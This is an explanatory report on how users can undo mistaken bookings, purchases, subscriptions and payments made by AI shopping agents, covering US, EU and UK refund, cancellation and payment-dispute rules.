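Stating the weekday with the date helps users catch some booking errors, since "Saturday, March 13" looks wrong to somebody who asked for a Friday, but it doesn't help if the agent books the right weekday in the wrong week. A better check is for the agent to compare the seller's confirmation with the user's original request, and to send the user both a day or two before free cancellation ends. Comparing the booking with the agent's own notes would miss any misunderstanding already in those notes.

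### The 24-hour rule for flights

US rules give air travellers some time to catch a mistaken booking. For reservations made a week or more before departure, the eCFR's *Customer Service Plan* requires airlines either to hold the reservation at the quoted fare without payment or to let the customer cancel it without penalty, for at least 24 hours. This federal regulation was still in force on July 9, 2026, a week after the government published its latest amendment to that section.

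Each airline chooses whether to offer a hold or a refund, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Refunds* page advises customers to check which before buying. If the airline offers only a hold, the agent should take it, because a user who pays immediately may have no right to a refund.

The rule doesn't entitle customers to free corrections. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*, airlines don't have to change a ticket bought for the wrong day or fix a misspelled name for free. Cancelling and rebooking may cost less than a change fee, unless the fare has risen. An attempted correction can also do harm. An early 2025 version of Southwest Airlines' *Customer Service Plan* offered free cancellation only for an "unchanged" reservation, so an agent that moved the flight and then decided to cancel it might have lost the refund.

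The rule doesn't cover tickets bought from travel agents or online booking sites, though some of these sellers offer similar terms. An AI agent told to find the lowest fare could save $10 by using a booking site but lose the right to cancel. An AI agent that buys on the airline's own website probably doesn't count as a travel agent, because the airline is still the seller, but the department's guidance doesn't address AI agents.

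For flights less than a week away, each airline sets its own refund terms. According to Daily Passport, customers who cancel within 24 hours of booking get a full refund from American Airlines if they booked at least two days before departure, and from Alaska Airlines if they booked at least one day before.

### When the airline changes the flight

A passenger who decides not to use a non-refundable ticket gets no refund if the flight runs as scheduled. If the airline cancels the flight for any reason, it owes a refund unless the passenger accepts another flight or other compensation. The same rule applies if the airline significantly changes the trip, which includes using a different airport or adding a connection. Leaving early or arriving late also counts if the difference is at least three hours on a domestic trip or six on an international one.

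An agent that manages the user's email can easily lose this refund. The airline will often offer a replacement flight or a voucher, and a passenger who accepts gives up the refund. If nobody replies and the passenger doesn't take the replacement flight, the refund comes automatically, but the airline will typically have cancelled the seat. Accepting the offer or archiving the email can therefore make the choice between the trip and the money for the user, so the agent should show the user the offer and its deadline.

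Eckert Seamans' *Aviation Regulatory Update* (2026) describes one temporary exception to the refund duty. Until July 7, 2027, the department won't enforce it when an airline only changes a flight's number, as long as the airline rebooks passengers on the renumbered flight and that flight runs without a significant change or delay. A passenger who doesn't want to take that flight may therefore get no refund. Marketplace's *If your next flight gets delayed or canceled, compensation could look different* (2026) describes a separate rule, now due in February 2027, under which ten kinds of disruption will no longer count as the airline's fault. Travellers may then have to pay for more of their own meals and hotel rooms. The refund for a cancelled flight shouldn't change, since it doesn't depend on fault.

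### Hotels, tables and the European exclusion

Hotels often sell the same room at two rates, one with free cancellation until a deadline and a cheaper one without refunds. Suppose the rates are $200 and $180, and the user will cancel with probability *p*, either because they change their mind or because the agent made a mistake. The flexible rate costs 200 × (1 − *p*) dollars on average, and the nonrefundable rate always costs $180, so the flexible rate is cheaper on average if *p* is above 10%. This assumes that the user notices any mistake before the deadline.

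Hotel cancellation deadlines are usually in the hotel's local time. In winter, a 6 pm deadline in Tokyo is 1 am the same day in Los Angeles, so a Californian who plans to cancel that afternoon will be too late.

Restaurants, clinics and hotels may also charge customers who don't turn up. A restaurant might charge $25 a person to the card the agent used to book, while a hotel might charge for one night or the whole stay. Telling the business after the cancellation deadline can still help, because it may fill the place and waive the fee.

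Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 makes an exception for hotel stays, car rental, catering and leisure services if the contract sets a specific date or period. Most of the directive doesn't apply to passenger transport, including flights. If an agent books a hotel in Lisbon for the wrong weekend, whether the guest can cancel depends on the hotel's own terms. A hotel voucher with no date usually still carries the right to withdraw.

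The exclusion exists because, as the directive's preamble explains, a seller who has set aside a room or a seat may find it hard to fill if the customer withdraws. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exclusion can also cover concert tickets bought through a ticketing company, if the organiser would bear the loss.

### A ticket for the wrong day

Suppose a user asks an agent in January for a flight on Friday, March 12, 2027, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for Saturday, March 13. It buys the ticket directly from a US airline that lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. Both flights cost $280 at the time of purchase, but the price of the Friday flight rises to $320 three days later and $520 the day before the trip. The airline charges $100 plus any difference in price to change the date of a standard-fare ticket, and it doesn't allow changes to basic-fare tickets.

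| The user notices | Route | Extra cost, standard fare | Extra cost, basic fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one hour | Buy the Friday ticket, then cancel the Saturday one for a full refund | $0 | $0 |
| After three days | Pay to change the date, or buy a second ticket | $140 | $320 |
| At check-in on Thursday | The same, if Friday's flight has a seat left | $340 | $520 |

After one hour, the mistake takes a few minutes to fix, but the user is without the $280 until the refund arrives, which can take seven business days on a credit card. Booking the Friday seat before cancelling is safer, because the seat could sell out or its price could jump. If the agent had used a booking site without free cancellation, the user would already have to pay a $100 change fee, or $280 for a second ticket.

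After three days, the holder of a basic ticket has to buy another one but can wait to cancel the first, because it becomes refundable if the airline later moves the Saturday flight by three hours or more. A card dispute is much less likely to succeed, because the airline sold the flight that the agent ordered.

On Thursday, the user tries to check in for Friday's flight and finds that check-in isn't open. The Friday flight may be full by then, so the user may no longer be able to fix the mistake by paying. If the agent had booked the previous Thursday by mistake, the airline's check-in reminder would have revealed the error a day before departure. But a user who overlooked the reminder would have missed the flight, and airlines often cancel the return leg when a passenger doesn't show up for the outward one.

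### Sellers that refuse agents

Some sellers don't want agents to make or cancel bookings. On November 11, 2026, United Airlines announced in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* that it was restricting unauthorised personal agents on its website and app and through travel agencies. It cited the risk of leaked account details and unintended purchases, and noted that a human has to confirm at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances.

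*United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the airline's new contract, which bars passengers from using an agent "to make, modify or service a Ticket", even if they supervise the software or approve what it does. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that the airline may cancel any reservation made this way. The federal refund duty might not help in that case, because it applies when the airline cancels the flight, not just one passenger's reservation.

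Delta's own assistant can book and change flights, but according to Cross the airline has no partnership that lets outside agents book directly. Southwest Airlines (2026) launched a plugin in October that lets customers plan flights in ChatGPT. Cross says the plugin sends customers to the airline's website, so they can still check the date before paying.

Under a ban like United's, an agent needs the user's help to undo a mistake. If it finds a wrong date at 3 am, with 20 hours left to cancel, it isn't allowed to cancel the ticket itself. It has to reach the user, who then has to sign in and do it. Before helping with any booking, an agent should find out whether the seller will let it cancel. If not, it should send the user the reservation number, a link to the cancellation page and the deadline as soon as the booking goes through.

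## The right to cancel purchases and subscriptions

An agent's mistaken order is usually a binding contract, so users need a right to cancel it. Shoppers in the EU and the UK can usually return an unwanted item within two weeks of delivery, whereas Americans mostly depend on the shop's policy. EU cancellation rights cover most goods that arrive in a parcel, but not flights, hotel rooms or other services booked for specific dates.

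### Does the agent's order bind the user?

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one self-heating mug for $30 and it orders 100. Stern and Greenwood use this example in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* to ask whether a user is bound when an agent makes this kind of mistake.

Forty-nine US states have enacted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. According to the official comments, the intention that a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine. An agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, so the order for 100 mugs is the user's.

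The commissioners foresaw programs that could learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. They suggested that if such programs appeared, courts could interpret the definition to account for them, but didn't propose a different rule.

The Act does let people cancel an order if they made an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent and that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. A shopper who typed 100 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page would probably qualify.

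The official comments limit this rule to human error and treat a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error, which falls under other rules. Stern and Greenwood instead read the rule as covering a shopping agent's mistakes too, so that users could reverse an order if their agent hadn't let them check it. The narrower reading fits the Act's wording better, since the Act requires an error "made by the individual", and a user who asked for one mug made no error. Many shops also show a confirmation page before payment, which is normally enough to rule out this kind of cancellation, even if only the agent saw the page.

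A user could also cancel if the shop had agreed to a procedure for catching errors and then skipped it. For example, the shop might have promised to send a text message before accepting any order for more than ten items. Ordinary shoppers are unlikely to have such an agreement.

That leaves the general law of mistake. As Stern and Greenwood summarise it, a person can escape a contract because of their own mistake if it concerned a basic assumption, had a serious effect on them, and wasn't a risk they had to bear. Either the other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. Paying $2,970 for 99 unwanted mugs is a serious effect. But a court might decide that people who let agents shop for them accept the risk of a misunderstanding. The shop might also have had no reason to suspect a mistake, since people do order 100 mugs for weddings.

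UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under the model law, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Under an optional article, the shop couldn't rely on the order for 100 mugs if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. However, the shop and the user can agree to exclude this article. The first condition may also become harder to meet as agents' mistakes become better known and so easier to expect.

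The model law leaves consumer protection rules in place and has no force until a country enacts it. The European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts aren't binding either. The institute, an association that drafts proposals for legal reform, adopted them in 2025, according to Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

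Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that banks and merchants treat an agent's purchase as the user's responsibility, because the user authorised the agent to act. Few people will go to court over a small purchase. A right to cancel without giving a reason is therefore very useful, since the user doesn't have to prove who made the mistake.

### Fourteen days in the EU

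The EU's Consumer Rights Directive, in the text on EUR-Lex (2022), gives consumers who buy online from a business 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. When the period starts depends on the purchase:

- for goods, when the user receives them, or when somebody the user named receives them, such as a friend getting a present
- for several items in one order, when the last item arrives
- for regular deliveries, when the first one arrives
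- for services and downloads, when the agent makes the contract

If the seller never tells the user about this right, the user gets another 12 months to cancel. If the seller does so during those 12 months, the user has 14 days from then.

The rule for goods suits agents' mistakes well because the parcel alerts the user. Somebody who first learns about the 100 mugs when they arrive still has two weeks to withdraw. A mistaken subscription to an online service is harder to notice because nothing arrives, and the two weeks start when the agent signs up, so the user may have less time left to cancel after noticing it.

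To withdraw, the user must send the seller a clear statement before the deadline. The user then has another 14 days to send the goods back. The seller must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery within 14 days of hearing about the withdrawal, but can wait until it has the goods or proof that the user posted them. It doesn't have to refund the extra cost of express delivery. The user normally pays the return postage, unless the seller agreed to pay it or failed to say that the user must.

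If the 100 mugs cost €30 each and posting them back costs €60, the user gets back €3,000 and loses €60. The user can open a box and check that a mug heats up, but may owe the shop for the mug's lost value if they drink from it for a week. The directive has no explicit rule on returning 99 mugs and keeping one. If the shop objects, the user can return all 100 and order one again.

The main exceptions are:

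- goods that the seller makes to the buyer's specifications or personalises
- food and other goods that spoil quickly
- sealed goods that can't go back for hygiene reasons once somebody has opened them
- sealed recordings and software, once opened
- downloads that have started and services that the seller has finished, if the buyer agreed to lose the right

A separate rule requires the button that places an order to carry words such as "order with obligation to pay". A consumer who clicks an unclear button isn't bound by the order. This protects a user whose agent clicks "Continue" and unknowingly buys something. The rule doesn't help if the button is clear, because an agent can click it without telling the user.

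Since June 19, 2026, online sellers have also had to provide a button for withdrawing from a contract. The new article, in the text from the Council of the European Union, requires the button to be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and to be available throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer gives a name, identifies the contract and says where to send the confirmation, then clicks a second button to confirm. The seller must promptly acknowledge the withdrawal, with its date and time. The consumer can use this record as evidence, since the consumer must prove the withdrawal.

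The requirement also applies to businesses outside the EU that sell to consumers there, according to ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026). Consumers can still withdraw by form or email, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*, so an agent has another way to cancel when it can't use the shop's website.

The article doesn't mention agents, but an agent should be able to handle the two clicks. It could also withdraw from the wrong purchase, and the shop wouldn't have to sell the item again at the old price, so the agent should check the order number before confirming.

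### The UK's new subscription rules

The UK kept the 14-day right to cancel online purchases when it left the EU, and its rules on returns and refunds are similar. The EU's withdrawal button came later and isn't part of UK law, but a British shop needs one if it sells to consumers in France.

Subscriptions are about to get their own rules under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* (2026), still a draft in early December, are the first regulations under the part of the Act that covers subscriptions. In August, O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham’s Subscription Trap Ban* that the government had brought the start date forward by three months.

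According to Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*, the draft guidance applies the new subscription rules to contracts consumers enter into on or after January 1, 2027, if Parliament approves. A subscription that an agent takes out this month would stay under the old rules. The new rules also exclude utilities, financial services and telecoms. Telecompaper's *UK govt announces new rules to end subscription traps* adds that certain charitable memberships for heritage and cultural organisations will be exempt.

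The Act provides a 14-day cooling-off period when a subscription starts, when a free or discounted trial becomes a full-price subscription, and whenever a contract renews for a year or more. According to Subscription Compass' *Subscription renewal reminder rules in the UK*, if a subscription has no trial, sellers must send a reminder for the renewal payment at the end of each six-month period, and an additional, earlier reminder for an annual renewal. A user could therefore pay for a mistaken monthly subscription for about half a year before the first reminder. If the same agent sorts the user's inbox, it might archive the reminder as routine mail.

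### Shop policies in the United States

No federal law gives Americans a general right to return an online purchase because they don't want it. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Cooling-Off Rule, which is sometimes mistaken for such a law, doesn't cover sales made entirely online, by post or by phone, so it excludes nearly everything an agent buys. The rule is meant to protect people from high-pressure selling in person. It gives buyers until midnight on the third business day after the sale to cancel certain purchases of at least $25 made at their home, or at least $130 made at a seller's temporary location, such as a hotel room or a fairground.

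Another federal rule does apply online. A seller that can't ship by the date it promised, or within 30 days if it gave no date, must let the buyer cancel for a full refund. The rule doesn't help a buyer whose parcel contains the wrong item.

Most shops accept returns because customers expect it. Thirty days is a common limit for clothes, and some shops allow much longer. But the shop decides whether to refund money or give store credit, who pays the postage, and which items are "final sale". State laws mostly just require shops to disclose these terms.

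If the mug shop accepts returns for 30 days and keeps 15% of the price, the user loses $450 plus postage. If the mugs were on final sale, the user could lose the whole $3,000. An agent looking for the lowest price is quite likely to choose a final-sale item, since shops often discount goods they won't take back. It should compare return terms as well as prices, especially for large orders.

### Cancelling an American subscription

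Many subscriptions use a negative option, which Rijo (2026) defines in *Explaining negative option billing* as any sales term that treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. Once an agent signs up, the charges continue until somebody cancels.

In 2024 the FTC adopted its "click to cancel" rule. It would have required, among other things, clear terms, express informed consent to automatic renewal and a simple way to cancel, according to Lerman Senter's *Click to Cancel Rule Vacated Ahead of July 14th Deadline*. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule on procedural grounds in July 2025, days before it was due to take effect. Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* explains that the FTC had not carried out a legally required preliminary analysis.

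The decision brought back a rule from 1973. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, the rule covers only prenotification plans, in which a seller announces its next product and ships it unless the customer declines, as book clubs used to do. It doesn't cover a typical streaming or software subscription.

On March 11, 2026, the FTC restarted its rulemaking by asking for comments by April 13 on whether to amend the old rule and which parts of the 2024 version to revive, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). BCLP's *I'm not dead yet* predicts that the process will take years.

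The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers to disclose the terms of an automatically renewing subscription, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. BCLP notes that the FTC used this law in 2025 to challenge Uber's subscription service. Roughly 30 states also have their own rules, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that New York City has required cancelling a subscription to be as easy as signing up since October 1.

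These rules mainly help users stop future payments. A user who discovers a $15 monthly subscription after five months can prevent the sixth payment, but canceling doesn't return the $75 already paid. The user might have a claim if the seller hid the terms. But if the terms were clear and the agent accepted them, the seller can argue that it got the required consent. It is unclear whether consent is "informed" when only the agent read the terms.

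### Clicks that close the window

An agent can give up the buyer's right to cancel while completing an otherwise correct purchase. For example, the EU right to withdraw from a download purchase ends once supply has begun if the buyer expressly agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged losing the right, and the seller confirmed this. Shops often put the agreement and the acknowledgement in a single checkbox next to the payment button. An agent trying to finish the purchase will probably tick it, particularly if the page won't continue otherwise. The draft British rules similarly end the initial cooling-off right for subscriptions that supply only digital content, according to Subscription Compass' *Digital subscriptions and apps*.

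A user could argue that they didn't expressly consent because the agent ticked the waiver box. But if the order counts as the user's act, a court may well treat the tick the same way. If the user wants a film for Saturday, the agent can avoid the problem by buying it on Saturday, or by buying it earlier from a shop that doesn't require the waiver until the download starts.

Services are easier to cancel. If an agent asks for a service to start immediately, a user in the EU can still withdraw within 14 days but pays for the part already supplied. A user who cancels a €30 monthly service after ten days, for example, pays €10. If nobody expressly asked for an immediate start, the user owes nothing.

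Personalising an item can also remove the right to cancel. An agent told to buy a pen as a graduation present may add the graduate's initials because engraving is free. Without the initials, the user could have returned the pen. Choosing blue from a standard list of colours doesn't have this effect, because the shop can sell a blue pen to someone else. The agent should leave optional engraving blank unless the user asked for it.

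With a free trial, the EU withdrawal period may end before the first charge. If an agent accepts a 30-day trial, the 14 days run from the day it signs up, so they end more than two weeks before the user has to pay. In a 2023 case about the tutoring service Sofatutor, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the consumer gets only one withdrawal period if the seller clearly explained that the trial would become a paid subscription. If the seller didn't explain this clearly, a new period starts when the paid subscription begins. The extra cooling-off period in Britain's new rules would help, because it starts around the time a charge might alert the user.

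When an agent signs a user up for a trial, it can often prevent the charge by cancelling straight away, since many services let the trial run to its end after cancellation. If cancelling would end the trial immediately, the agent can schedule the cancellation for a few days before the first payment and tell the user the date.

### Five purchases compared

The following table assumes the user bought from a business and nothing is faulty. The American entries describe common shop policies, which vary widely.

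| Purchase | Place | Window | Cost of undoing | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat in a standard size | EU | 14 days from delivery | Usually return postage | Money tied up until the refund |
| | US | Set by the shop, often 30 days | Nothing, postage or a return fee | The same, or store credit instead of money |
| Engraved bracelet | EU | No legal right | The full price, unless the shop agrees to cancel | A bracelet with the wrong name |
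| | US | Usually none | The same | The same |
| Film download | EU | 14 days from purchase, or until the download starts if the buyer waived the right | Nothing within the window | A record of the purchase |
| | US | Set by the shop, often none after the download starts | Nothing if the shop agrees | The same |
| Fresh groceries | EU | Until the shop's deadline for changing the order | Nothing before the deadline, the full price afterwards | Food to eat or give away |
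| | US | The same | The same | The same |
| Monthly cloud storage | EU | 14 days from signing up | A charge for the days used | Files to move elsewhere |
| | US | No general right to a refund; cancel before the next charge | Usually the payments already made | The same |

The coat is compensable in both places, and the American buyer may do better. Suppose the coat arrives five days after the order and the user opens the parcel 15 days after it arrives. The EU right to cancel would have expired the day before, while a shop with a 30-day return policy would still accept the coat. But within the 14 days, the shop can't refuse the European buyer's return or give store credit instead of a refund.

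Location makes little difference for the bracelet and the groceries, because nobody has a general right to return them. Mistakes with either are legally irreversible once the engraver has started or the food has arrived, though a generous shop may still help. The grocery mistakes are much less severe, because the user can eat the wrong pasta, and even a hundred extra bananas cost less than many bracelets.

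The legal difference is largest for the storage subscription, but it lasts only a short time. If the subscription costs 10 euros or dollars for a 30-day month, the European who withdraws after ten days pays about €3.33, while the American has usually paid the full $10. After seven months, each has paid 70 and can normally only stop future charges. Someone who checks their card statement every month will lose far less than someone who relies on either legal system.

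### A safety device that sellers pay for

A cancellation window lets a user correct an agent's mistakes after the purchase, when the user can see what the agent bought. A user who is confident of being able to cancel can also let an agent buy an ordinary coat without supervision, since the worst likely result is having to mail it back.

The directive's preamble justifies the right of withdrawal by explaining that online shoppers can't see the goods before they buy. This reasoning assumes that shoppers know what they ordered and only have to decide whether they like it. But an agent's user may not know about the order, and with a download or a subscription there may be no delivery to alert them. As with bookings, the agent should therefore report each purchase immediately, with the deadline for cancelling.

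The other objection is that sellers pay for mistakes they didn't cause. When an EU shop takes back a coat, it refunds the original delivery charge, inspects the coat and may resell it at a discount. Suppose each return costs the shop €12 and agents get 3% of orders wrong. That adds an average of €0.36 to the cost of each order an agent places, and the shop will probably recover some of it by raising prices for everyone. Agents could also increase returns by ordering a coat in three sizes and sending two back. People already do this legally, but an agent makes the ordering and paperwork almost effortless.

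There is a reasonable case for making a business bear the cost of errors its own system causes. According to the commissioners' comments on the American Act, its error rule encourages businesses to add confirmation screens. This reasoning is weaker when a customer's agent misreads "one" as "100". A shop can question unusual quantities, but it can't improve the agent. If returns become expensive enough, the shop may refuse orders from agents or, in the US, shorten its return period for everyone.

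The company that runs the agent is better able to reduce these mistakes, but neither the directive's withdrawal rules nor the American Act requires it to pay for the return. UNCITRAL's model law leaves any claim against that company to other law. The company could promise to cover return postage and restocking fees when its agent doesn't follow a clear instruction. That would protect the user who asked for one mug and give the company a reason to make the agent check the quantity before paying.

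## Getting money back after a mistaken payment

Cancelling a contract and reversing a payment are separate steps, and neither guarantees the other. A shopper who withdraws from a purchase no longer owes the price but may have to wait for the shop to return the money. If the shopper instead gets the bank to reverse the payment while the contract still stands, the shop can demand the money again.

Getting a refund from the bank does not cancel the purchase. Under the main scheme for euro direct debits, customers can get a refund from their bank within eight weeks without giving a reason. If an agent orders €200 of printer ink and the shop collects the money by direct debit, the user can get the €200 back this way, but still has the ink and owes the shop €200 until they withdraw from the contract.

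Cancelling with the seller before going to the bank is usually best, because a seller's failure to pay a refund it owes is a standard ground for disputing a card payment, while an agent's bad choice rarely is. If the shop accepts the ink back and then doesn't pay, the user has a much stronger case than when the ink arrived.

### Six ways to pay

This table ranks payment methods from the easiest to reverse to the hardest, assuming nobody committed fraud. The time limits are typical American ones.

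| Method | Who can reverse it | Usual time limit | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The card's issuer | 60 days from the statement by law, often 120 days under network rules | Wrong charge, goods missing or not as agreed, refund not paid |
| Debit card | The user's bank | The same | The same, though complaints about goods rely on network rules |
| Wallet balance | The wallet company | 180 days at PayPal | Goods missing or very different from their description |
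| Ordinary bank transfer | The sender's bank, if the money is still there | Five banking days | Duplicate payment, wrong amount or wrong recipient |
| Instant payment | The recipient | None | The recipient's goodwill |
| Cryptocurrency | The recipient | None | The recipient's goodwill |

To reverse a card payment, the cardholder asks the bank that issued the card to dispute it. If that bank accepts the complaint, it sends the shop's bank a chargeback with a code for the reason. The shop can give up the money or send evidence, such as proof of delivery. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides.

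Credit cards rank highest for getting money back, partly because the user hasn't paid yet. Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, lets cardholders withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. With a debit card, the money has already left the user's account. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from bank accounts, gives the bank ten business days to investigate, or up to 90 days for a card purchase if it provisionally returns the money.

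Regulation E covers many kinds of payment but few of the mistakes an agent might make. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* list debit cards, bank transfers, prepaid accounts and payments between individuals among the payments covered. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* lists the errors that a bank must investigate, which include unauthorised transfers, incorrect transfers and the bank's own arithmetic mistakes, but not unwanted goods.

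A digital wallet that only stores card details is not a separate account, so the user disputes the payment with the card issuer. A wallet that holds a balance usually counts as an account, and its provider may offer its own guarantee. Capital Brief's *OpenAI, PayPal partner to launch first payments wallet on ChatGPT* reported that the deal would include PayPal's buyer protection and dispute service.

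Bank transfers are riskier because the recipient hasn't agreed to any network's rules on faulty goods. If an agent sends $1,500 instead of $150, the bank may be able to reverse the transfer, but not if the recipient has emptied the account. A transfer scheduled for next week is much easier to fix, since the user can cancel it before the bank sends it.

An instant payment arrives within seconds, after which the bank can only ask for the money back. Britain makes an exception when a criminal has tricked somebody into paying. The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains that the sender's bank must usually reimburse the customer, up to £85,000, and the recipient's bank covers half of the reimbursement. The rule doesn't apply when an agent pays an honest stranger by mistake.

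No bank or network can reverse a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and MoonPay Let ChatGPT Users Buy Crypto Without Leaving Chats* describes an app that fills in the currency, the blockchain and the amount, then sends the user to MoonPay's checkout to confirm. The user should check all three at the checkout before confirming. Paying by credit card wouldn't help much after a mistake, because MoonPay would have delivered what the order specified.

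### Why an agent's mistake usually counts as authorised

The strongest protections are for unauthorised payments. When a thief spends $2,000 with a stolen debit card, the user loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft. The limit rises to $500 if they take longer, and it doesn't cover payments the thief makes more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first one. With a stolen credit card, the user loses at most $50. But if the user's own agent spends the $2,000 by mistake, the user may lose all of it.

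The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of Regulation E, defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers made by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, password or other means of access. The official comments give the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make them.

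An AI agent doesn't clearly fit this definition, because the rule defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. The user bears the loss on either reading. If the agent is only a tool, the user made the payment, and if the "person" is the company running the agent, the user gave that company access.

Regulation Z's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) treats a use as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit. The regulation has no exception for people who received the card from its owner. Apparent authority depends on how the cardholder has made things look to others. An agent told to find boots but not buy them has no actual authority to buy, but if it orders through the user's account with their saved card, the shop has little reason to doubt the order.

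KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported in October that a group including Bank of America, Capital One and ING had told consumers to be careful about the permissions they give shopping agents. If an authorised agent misunderstands the user, the user may be liable for the charge. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only credit card provider that currently offers protection against incorrect AI purchases. Kiplinger also passes on a recommendation to give the agent a separate checking account with a small balance. That limits the loss but means paying by debit card or bank transfer, so a credit card with a low limit may be better.

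Disconnecting an agent in its own app doesn't notify the bank. Under the comments on Regulation E, a user who also tells the bank that the agent may no longer make payments has a much better claim if the agent makes another one.

Fraud against an agent is harder to classify. If a fake shop tricks the agent into revealing a debit card number and a criminal then uses it, the payment is probably unauthorised, because the comments cover access obtained from the consumer by fraud. If the fake shop instead gets the agent to press "pay", the bank can argue that the user's agent made the payment.

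### Consent in the EU and the UK

The EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, which the EU is replacing, treats a payment as authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way they had agreed with their bank. A record that somebody used the right password isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. Customers have 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. A customer who wasn't grossly negligent can lose at most €50, or £35 under the UK's version.

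This sounds better for users than the American rules, but someone whose agent makes a mistaken payment may still struggle to get the money back. A user who gave the agent standing permission to buy groceries has arguably consented to every grocery order. Giving the agent a banking password may break the bank's terms, and the bank could call that gross negligence. Ashurst, another law firm, says the legal framework lags behind the technology and advises firms to think carefully about authority and informed consent.

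One European refund rule suits purchases by agents rather well. If a customer approves a payment without knowing the exact amount, and the shop collects more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer can ask the bank for a refund within eight weeks. The UK has a similar rule. A user who let an agent keep the printer supplied might have a claim if the shop charged €900, but not if the user had seen and approved that total.

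British credit card users have a further right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974. For an item costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, the card company is liable along with the seller if the seller breaks the contract or makes a false statement. This doesn't help when the agent orders the wrong item and the seller delivers exactly what was ordered.

### Four kinds of mistake

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one pair of black boots for $120, and the order goes wrong. Whether the user can dispute the payment depends mainly on whether the shop or the agent made the mistake.

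| Mistake | If the shop made it | If the agent made it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item: brown boots arrive | Dispute the payment if the shop won't put it right | Return them |
| Wrong amount: the card statement shows $1,200 | Dispute the extra $1,080 | Return the nine extra pairs |
| Purchase never requested: the user only wanted suggestions | Dispute a charge for which there was no order | Cancel or return; a dispute is possible but doubtful |
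| Right item, poor choice: another shop had the same boots for $80 | Usually no mistake by the shop | Return them |

A user who wanted black boots but received brown ones should check the order confirmation before contacting the bank, to find out whether the agent ordered the wrong color or the shop sent it. The shop broke the contract if the confirmation lists black boots, but not if it lists brown ones.

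An agent's poor choice of product is the hardest mistake to dispute. TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, points out that the user may never have seen the alternatives, because the agent made the selection. Visa's published list of dispute reasons has no code for a good product that the user wouldn't have picked. Adding one would be difficult, since any buyer who later found a lower price could claim that their agent should have found it.

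Fraud claims have the strongest protection, but reporting an agent's mistake as fraud would be a false statement if the user had approved the order. The shop may also have a record of the approval, and could refuse to serve the user again.

### Recording what the user allowed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, initially for dots belonging to US subscribers on the Pro plan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how a purchase works:

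1. The user adds a card once.
2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves with a check on their device, such as Face ID or a fingerprint.
4. The wallet records what the user allowed the agent to buy.
5. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date.

ChatGPT Wallet hides the real card number from both the agent and the shop, so a careless agent can't leak it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says users keep their card's existing protections "for eligible disputes". Constantin gives a defective item as an example of such a dispute and notes that the shop still controls returns. The wallet therefore gives the user no new right to a refund when the agent buys the wrong thing.

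Google's Agent Payments Protocol is a shared format for recording what a user has authorized an agent to buy. In the first version, published in September 2025, a user who is present signs the exact basket and price. A user who won't be present signs limits in advance, such as running shoes under $120, and the agent may buy only within them. Another record shows the card network and the issuer that an agent took part.

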